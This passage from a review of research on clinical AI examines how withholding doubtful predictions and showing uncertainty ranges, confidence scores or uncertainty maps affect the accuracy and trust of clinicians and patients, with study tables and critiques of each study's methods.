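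The model used chest X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics, and 75% of its 135 predictions (three per patient) were correct. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, in 23 patients, of which only about 10% were correct. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were correct.

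The table covers only the 28 conditions with unreliable predictions. A false positive is a diagnosis or treatment for a condition the patient did not have, and a false negative is a failure to diagnose or treat a condition the patient had. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Working alone | Saw the wrong predictions | Saw "the model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
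| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different diagnostic accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.)

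Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points and their treatment accuracy by 12. Withholding those predictions recovered nine of the points in diagnosis but only five in treatment. The team compared each AI group with clinicians working alone but did not report a test of the two AI groups against each other, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

Clinicians who saw the message also missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working alone. The abstract reports increases of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments. These are relative increases, equivalent to 7 and 11 percentage points. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

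In diagnosis, the extra misses came with a drop of seven percentage points in false positives, perhaps because clinicians became more reluctant to name a condition when the tool withheld its prediction. In treatment, no improvement offset the extra misses. Treatment decisions may be easier to sway than diagnoses. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, found that radiology residents who had categorized an image correctly changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

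Withholding the wrong predictions, however, did not noticeably increase missed treatments compared with showing them. The rate was 41% when clinicians saw the predictions and 42% when they saw a message that the model was deferring. The message was therefore associated with about as many missed treatments as a score that called a condition unlikely when the patient had it.

Clinicians also benefited from the 107 better predictions, which raised their treatment accuracy on those conditions from 76% without the model to 81% in one group and 83% in the other. When the two sets are weighted by size, treatment accuracy is roughly 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every prediction and 77% with selective prediction. For this mix of cases, a hospital would probably still do better with selective prediction than with no model, unless it considered a missed treatment much worse than an unnecessary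 one.

### How clinicians read a missing prediction

Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations for the misses. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. Before starting, they had to pass a check that they understood the message to mean the model was giving no opinion and might or might not suspect the condition, but passing it does not guarantee that they applied this definition six cases later. Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may settle on pneumonia.

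The team also suggests that the message made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This explanation seems the weakest, because the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

Every clinician assessed the patients without AI first, and missed treatments then rose by similar amounts in both groups. Fatigue or haste late in the 20-minute survey could have contributed to the increase. A group that assessed all nine patients without AI would have shown how much they contributed.

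With many real systems, it would be a mistake to take a blank as reassurance. Suppose a system withheld the scores closest to the cutoff between "unlikely" and "likely". Jabbour and colleagues set their model's COPD cutoff to label 8% of patients positive, so a borderline patient scored higher than about nine in ten. A blank for COPD would then be a reason to suspect the disease more than usual.

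The wording of the message may therefore matter. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs. Telling them that the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues that systems should distinguish between asking for more information and handing over the case, a distinction that a plain refusal to answer does not make.

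### Clinicians who had used such tools before

The 78 clinicians who reported experience with AI in their practice coped better with withheld predictions than the other 181.

| Treatment decisions | Working alone | Saw the wrong predictions | Saw "the model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with AI experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Accuracy, without | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| False negatives, with AI experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |
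| False negatives, without | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Experienced clinicians recovered all of their lost accuracy and missed hardly any more treatments than when working alone. This is only thin evidence that training solves the problem. The team did not test the subgroup differences for significance because the groups were too small, and the interval around the 37% runs from 24 to 52%. In diagnosis, experienced clinicians missed more under selective prediction (45%) than alone (40%). The survey question also asked about "a clinical decision support tool", so some of the experience may have been with simple alerts.

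The experienced group was older and included more physicians (83%, compared with 69%). But being a physician does not explain the result, because physicians as a whole missed 43% of treatments when they saw the message and 32% when they worked alone. The professions differed more clearly in their response to wrong predictions, which cut diagnostic accuracy from 68% to 45% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 64% to 58% among physicians.

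### Follow-up work in 2026

No replication with clinicians appears to have been published as of December 2026. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites the study as evidence that deferral moves error instead of removing it. For diagnosis, that is fair when the comparison is with clinicians working alone. It is less fair when the comparison is with clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, because that group had many more false positives.

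In the closest follow-up, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 members of the public eight personal finance decisions each. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the team measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

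| | AI always advised | AI had sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to lower mental effort, but estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. The experiment measured how people treated later advice, not their errors on the decisions where advice was missing, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about misses. But if doctors respond as the self-rated experts did, withholding some predictions may lead them to follow the remaining ones more readily, including the wrong ones.

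### When only the model's uncertainty can decide

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the physicians' verdicts. They did this to study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the withholding rule. A hospital treating a new patient has no such verdict, so it has to rely on something like the model's confidence and will withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

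The survey results roughly indicate how good such a rule must be. In treatment decisions, withholding a wrong prediction raised accuracy by 5 points. Withholding a correct one would lower it by about 6, the difference between 76% for clinicians alone and about 82% with a good prediction. Withholding therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 55% of the withheld predictions are wrong. For diagnosis, the gain is 9 points and the loss 6, so the share must exceed 40%. These estimates assume that all errors are equally harmful. They also assume that clinicians who see the message instead of a correct prediction do as well as they would alone, which may be optimistic.

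In the experiment, about 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The orthopedic system would also pass, at about 62%. For the emergency program the share was 24% (67 of 277), so hiding those diagnoses would do more harm than showing them if clinicians reacted to the program as they did in the survey. The 0.70 threshold would still be useful for other purposes, such as choosing which diagnoses need a second look.

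A confidence threshold cannot remove errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the four wrong diagnoses that the emergency program kept, its confidence had jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 after a single imaging report. One of the four may not be an error. The scan, taken the day after a gallbladder removal, showed bleeding, which the program diagnosed, while the hospital's recorded diagnosis was the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the operation.

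Bao and colleagues also replaced the decisive test results with normal findings. The program's overall accuracy fell to 22.2%. It rightly became much less confident and answered only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of those answers was wrong, compared with one in 67 on the real records at the same threshold.

Language models may be worse at declining to answer when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions or ask for more information first. The model declined only five of those 38.

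A second model can instead detect likely errors. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on emergency department records to predict when the main model would be wrong or uncertain. When the main model outperformed the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians achieved alone. But the study simulated the clinicians' responses, using rules for when they accept a prediction and none for how they react to a missing one. Brown and colleagues say the effect on real clinicians needs more study.

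Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* sets the threshold for withholding predictions to keep errors within a chosen limit, such as at most 5% of the answers the system gives. It uses a form of conformal prediction, so it needs expert-labeled cases from the same hospital. An answer counts as wrong if it disagrees with the experts' label.

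## How clinicians and patients read ranges on the screen

A hospital can show every prediction with its uncertainty instead of withholding the doubtful ones. Clinicians then have to interpret a range or a confidence score themselves. Researchers have mostly asked clinicians whether they like such displays, and have less often checked whether the displays improve decisions.

### A smart home that watches for urinary infections

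Urinary tract infections in older people can cause confusion, dizziness or falls, and often go unnoticed until they are severe. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for flare-ups using motion and door sensors in people's homes. It computes daily measures such as the number of bathroom visits at night, and a logistic regression converts five of them into a probability of infection for that day. The reference standard is a nurse's label for each day, based on weekly remote visits. The data cover 117 days from eight people, and nurses labeled 56 of those days as infections.

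The system uses a version of conformal prediction to turn the probability into a range on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. Give each past day a position on the scale, 0.75 if the nurse recorded an infection and 0.25 if not.
2. For each day in the calibration set, square the difference between this position and the model's probability. Divide the result by a factor that is 2 when the probability is 50% and falls to 1.5 when it is 0 or 100%.
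3. Find the smallest limit that at least 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new day, center the range on 0.75 if the model's probability is at least 50%, and on 0.25 otherwise. Include every value whose score is within the limit.

If the whole range is above 0.5, the system reports an infection, and if the whole range is below 0.5, it reports no infection. If the range crosses 0.5, the system reports "I don't know", unless a separate calculation puts at least 90% of the probability on one side of 0.5.

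Step 4 uses the model's probability only to choose a side, so a day with a 51% probability of infection gets the same range as a day with 99%, a flaw that a nurse could not see on the screen. The ranges also cannot have the promised 90% coverage. Their average width was 0.20, and a range of that width around 0.75 does not reach 0.25, the position of a day without infection. So it contains the position of the recorded label only when the model's answer is right, which was on about 70% of days.

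The published formulas would not produce such narrow ranges, so the reported ranges probably came from a different calculation. Because the model was wrong on about three days in ten, the limit in step 3 cannot be lower than the smallest possible score for a wrong answer, which is 0.25² / 2 = 0.031. Even at that minimum, the range around 0.75 runs from 0.50 to 0.97.

Abstaining improved accuracy only slightly. The model alone was right on 69% of test days. With the ranges, it abstained on 22% of days and was right on 72% of the rest. Each test used only about 12 days, so chance could easily explain the difference. The team also tried naive intervals, which extend one standard deviation on either side of the average estimate from many decision trees. These were 0.60 wide on average and led the system to abstain on 73% of days.

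Ugwu and colleagues then showed 42 nurses plots of the three outputs, and the nurses rated on a seven-point scale whether each was clear, trustworthy and useful for decisions. The nurses were about evenly split on the plain prediction. Most rated the naive intervals poorly, and most agreed that the calibrated ones were clear, trustworthy and useful.

The nurses gave opinions in a survey and made no decisions about patients. Their comments suggest that some of the approval depended on how narrow the ranges were. One nurse wrote, "If the confidence range was smaller, I would be more inclined" to use the tool for diagnosis. Ugwu and colleagues take this as support for their narrower ranges, but a developer could get the same approval by drawing ranges that are too narrow. Another nurse asked for outcome data before relying on the tool, which is a better test than approval.

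### A range that comes with a suggested test

A wide range is more useful if clinicians know how to narrow it. SepsisLab, a research prototype first described in 2023, shows a range for a patient's sepsis risk and suggests the laboratory tests that would narrow it most.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by interviewing five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model. All six ignored its score, complaining that it came too late, was often wrong and did not help them decide what to do next.

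Patients who have just arrived in the emergency room have few laboratory results, and SepsisLab bases its range on the missing ones. It repeatedly fills in plausible values for the missing tests, recalculates the risk of sepsis over the next four hours each time, and uses the spread of these risk estimates as the range. To rank the missing tests, it tries 500 possible results for each one and averages the spread that remains. For example, if the spread is 15 points now and would fall to 9 with a lactate result or 13 with a white cell count, lactate ranks higher. Clinicians can select a test to see how much its result would probably narrow the range.

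In a test on past intensive care records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the system chose. This is good evidence that the system picks informative tests.

The range is less trustworthy because it covers only the uncertainty from missing results. Once every result is in, the range shrinks to a single value, even though a model with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes mistakes. The most informative test for the model may also be unnecessary for the patient if the whole range is already above the treatment threshold.

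The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten past patients in sessions of about 30 minutes. All liked the risk forecast and the test suggestions, and one warned about information overload. Zhang and colleagues did not measure diagnoses, orders or accuracy, and had no comparison group.

They chose a shaded band partly because earlier research had found that people place high trust in confidence intervals but judge risk more accurately with other displays. They considered the band adequate because clinicians would use it to compare risks and would not need exact values. Still, trust is a questionable reason for choosing a medical display if another one helps people judge risk more accurately.

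### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

Lower trust in a model can be an improvement if its advice is poor. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images in each of five stages. They had no help in the first stage and saw the AI's suggestion in the second. From the third stage on, they also saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

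The team counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence. Compared with showing no score, showing low confidence reduced trust by 0.16 points from an average of 3.03 on a five-point scale. It also reduced agreement with the AI and slowed clinicians. Showing high confidence raised trust by 0.10 points, which could be chance, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase.

The accuracy results probably contain a misprint. The paper reports that accuracy fell by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points with high confidence and by a nonsignificant 8.7 points with low confidence. Given the published *p*-values, the standard errors would have to be about 0.6 and 21 points, which is implausible because the two standard errors for trust are nearly equal. If the paper swapped the two falls, both standard errors are about 3.7 points, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points with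 high confidence, from about 74%.

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance on the AI. But every clinician saw the images without scores first, so fatigue or harder images could also have contributed. If low-confidence predictions were wrong more often, clinicians responded sensibly to them, but the team did not report trust separately for right and wrong advice. Neither version of the figures shows that the scores improved diagnosis.

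### Uncertainty maps for spinal tuberculosis

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows where a model may be wrong. Their AI outlines infected areas on MRI scans, which helps surgeons decide how much tissue to remove. The team repeated each prediction 150 times with random parts of the network switched off and colored the areas where the predictions were uncertain.

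The AI made more errors in cases where the maps showed higher uncertainty. In 50 patients from two other hospitals, it misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. The reference standard was a single radiologist's outline.

Nine physicians then reviewed 30 cases each, half with the map and half without. With the map, average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior physicians, by 0.4, but each level had only three physicians.

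Duan and colleagues chose ten cases with good outlines, ten with medium ones and ten with poor ones, but they did not report trust separately for good and bad outlines. The rise in trust may therefore not have been an improvement. The invented figures below show two very different reactions that would both produce the published averages.

| | 20 good or medium outlines | 10 poor outlines | Average trust |
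|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Map helps physicians spot poor outlines | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Map makes every outline seem reliable | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Physicians rated the quality of the outlines at 3.7 with the map of doubtful areas and 3.4 without it, although the map does not change the outlines. They also finished their reviews faster with the map, which could mean that they went straight to the doubtful areas or that they checked less. In four of the five cases in which the AI had obviously failed, the map marked the area the AI got wrong. The published results do not show whether physicians acted on the warning, and the team did not measure surgical decisions.

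### Percentages and frequencies

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) measured the decisions of only 50 members of the public, none of them trained in skin cancer. They judged whether 15 lesions were cancer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the lesions. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second also saw its raw confidence as a percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For a confidence of 72%, the fourth group read that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, of which 51 would actually be benign.

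Participants initially disagreed with the AI in 375 of 750 judgments and switched to its answer in 200 of those. The table shows how often they switched when the AI was wrong, and whether they switched more often when its confidence was higher.

| Display | Switched to a wrong answer | More switching at higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 8 of 18 (44%) | No |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | No |
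| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | No |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

Only showing the AI's confidence as a frequency made people rely on it more when it was more confident. When participants agreed with the AI on a wrong answer, those who saw no confidence display became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident. Yet people who saw frequencies did not report understanding the AI's uncertainty any better than those who saw percentages.

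No format reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted, and the differences in the second column could be due to chance. One reason is that the AI sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. It classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had at first correctly identified it as cancer. Across all formats, participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

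The advantage of frequencies may partly come from the numbers chosen. The display squares the confidence, so 60% becomes 36 correct cases in 100 and 95% becomes 90. This makes the gap between a doubtful and a confident prediction look larger than it does in percentages. Comparing the display with the simpler statement that 72 of 100 similar lesions are benign would show whether the wording or the larger gap accounts for the advantage.

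Medical experts also accept wrong answers when the screen shows an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw images of blood cells with a model's answer and its uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong answers had a low uncertainty score, so some experts may have read the score correctly and been misled by it.

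### Ranges around health risks for patients and the public

Patients differ in how they interpret a range and what they want to do about it. Riley and colleagues imagine men with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and a range of 0.1 to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

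Education seems to affect how people react to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval. In the groups with less education, the interval caused confusion and lowered trust in the information. Women in the groups with more education were more accepting of the interval and generally thought patients should see it.

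The review also covers studies of range estimates for environmental health risks. Between 25 and 49% of participants took a range as a sign that the source was honest and competent, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A range can therefore reduce some readers' trust even when it describes the evidence honestly.

In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, several members of the public called the range around a personal risk score superfluous, possibly because they already assumed such scores were uncertain. Doubts about the underlying data seemed to lower their trust in the tool, but doubts about the score itself did not. Many participants, and many primary care physicians, said that the tool might worry people. One physician thought it would help in talking with patients who were more frightened than their risk justified. These comments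 concern the risk score as a whole, so they do not show that the range added to the worry.

The evidence on willingness to act is better. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomized trials in the United States and Norway in which people read the results of a study on wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. People who also read about the uncertainty of the evidence, or saw a margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear glasses if cases surged. In Norway, a margin of error combined with plain language also made the information seem less trustworthy. The effect in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance.

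The researchers find it logical that people are less willing to act when they are less sure of a benefit. This is reasonable if low certainty is a reason to expect a smaller benefit. But if the margin of error only adds a range around the same average, the statin arithmetic suggests that the range should not change the choice. Glasses are also inexpensive, so even a small expected benefit could justify them. The trials measured what people intended to do about an average effect, which may differ from how patients react to a range around their own risk.

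The wording of a range might affect how people read it. For a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence, Riley and colleagues suggest telling a woman that of 100 people with the same estimated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence. The skin cancer experiment gives some reason to prefer frequencies like these, but it tested a single confidence figure, not a range.

### How people misread a range

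Even professionals who work with charts can misread an error band. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. They saw forecasts of care demand and staff absences, with and without shaded 95% bands. The forecasts were about staffing, not patients' health, but a graph of a patient's predicted risk could use the same kind of band.

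The team scored participants' choices of days from 0 for none correct to 1 for a perfect answer. With the bands on the screen, participants scored 0.94 when asked which days needed action. They scored only 0.38 when asked on which days the demand forecast was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the absence forecast was most uncertain. Many looked for the band's peak or trough instead of its width, and some confused the band with the forecast itself. A note explaining how to read the band did not prevent these errors.

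The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but people who misread the bands could not have adjusted their confidence correctly. Several participants did not know how to use the information, though one planner suggested scheduling extra staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

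The table shows this misreading and four others for the patient whose estimated risk of dying after a heart attack was 24%, with a range of 8 to 58%. The middle of that range is 33%, well above the best estimate.

| Misreading | What the reader would conclude | Evidence that people do this |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the middle of the range as the best estimate | The risk is 33% | Not tested in the studies above |
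| Treating every value as equally likely | The risk has an even chance of being above 33%, when the chance is roughly 30% | Not tested in the studies above |
| Choosing the end that fits a prior belief | The risk is 8%, or it is 58% | Suggested by *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, without a test |
| Ignoring the range | The 24% is as reliable as any other calculated risk | Some people found a range superfluous in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* |
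| Confusing the height of a band with its width | A patient with a higher upper limit must have a less certain estimate | Observed by Rollwagen and colleagues |

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty when it is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat each output as either correct or incorrect.

van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, propose replacing numerical uncertainty scores with traffic-light categories, because a numerical threshold can become a "magic cutoff" that doctors apply without thinking. Their example is a model that estimates how aggressive a tumor of the thymus is. It would show a warning when the patient's scan is unlike those in the training data.

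Colors would probably prevent errors such as mistaking the middle of a range for the best estimate. But someone still has to choose the cutoff between green and red, and the doctor can no longer see how close a patient is to it. Colors also hide whether the range crosses the treatment threshold. van Daalen and colleagues have not tested the categories on clinicians.
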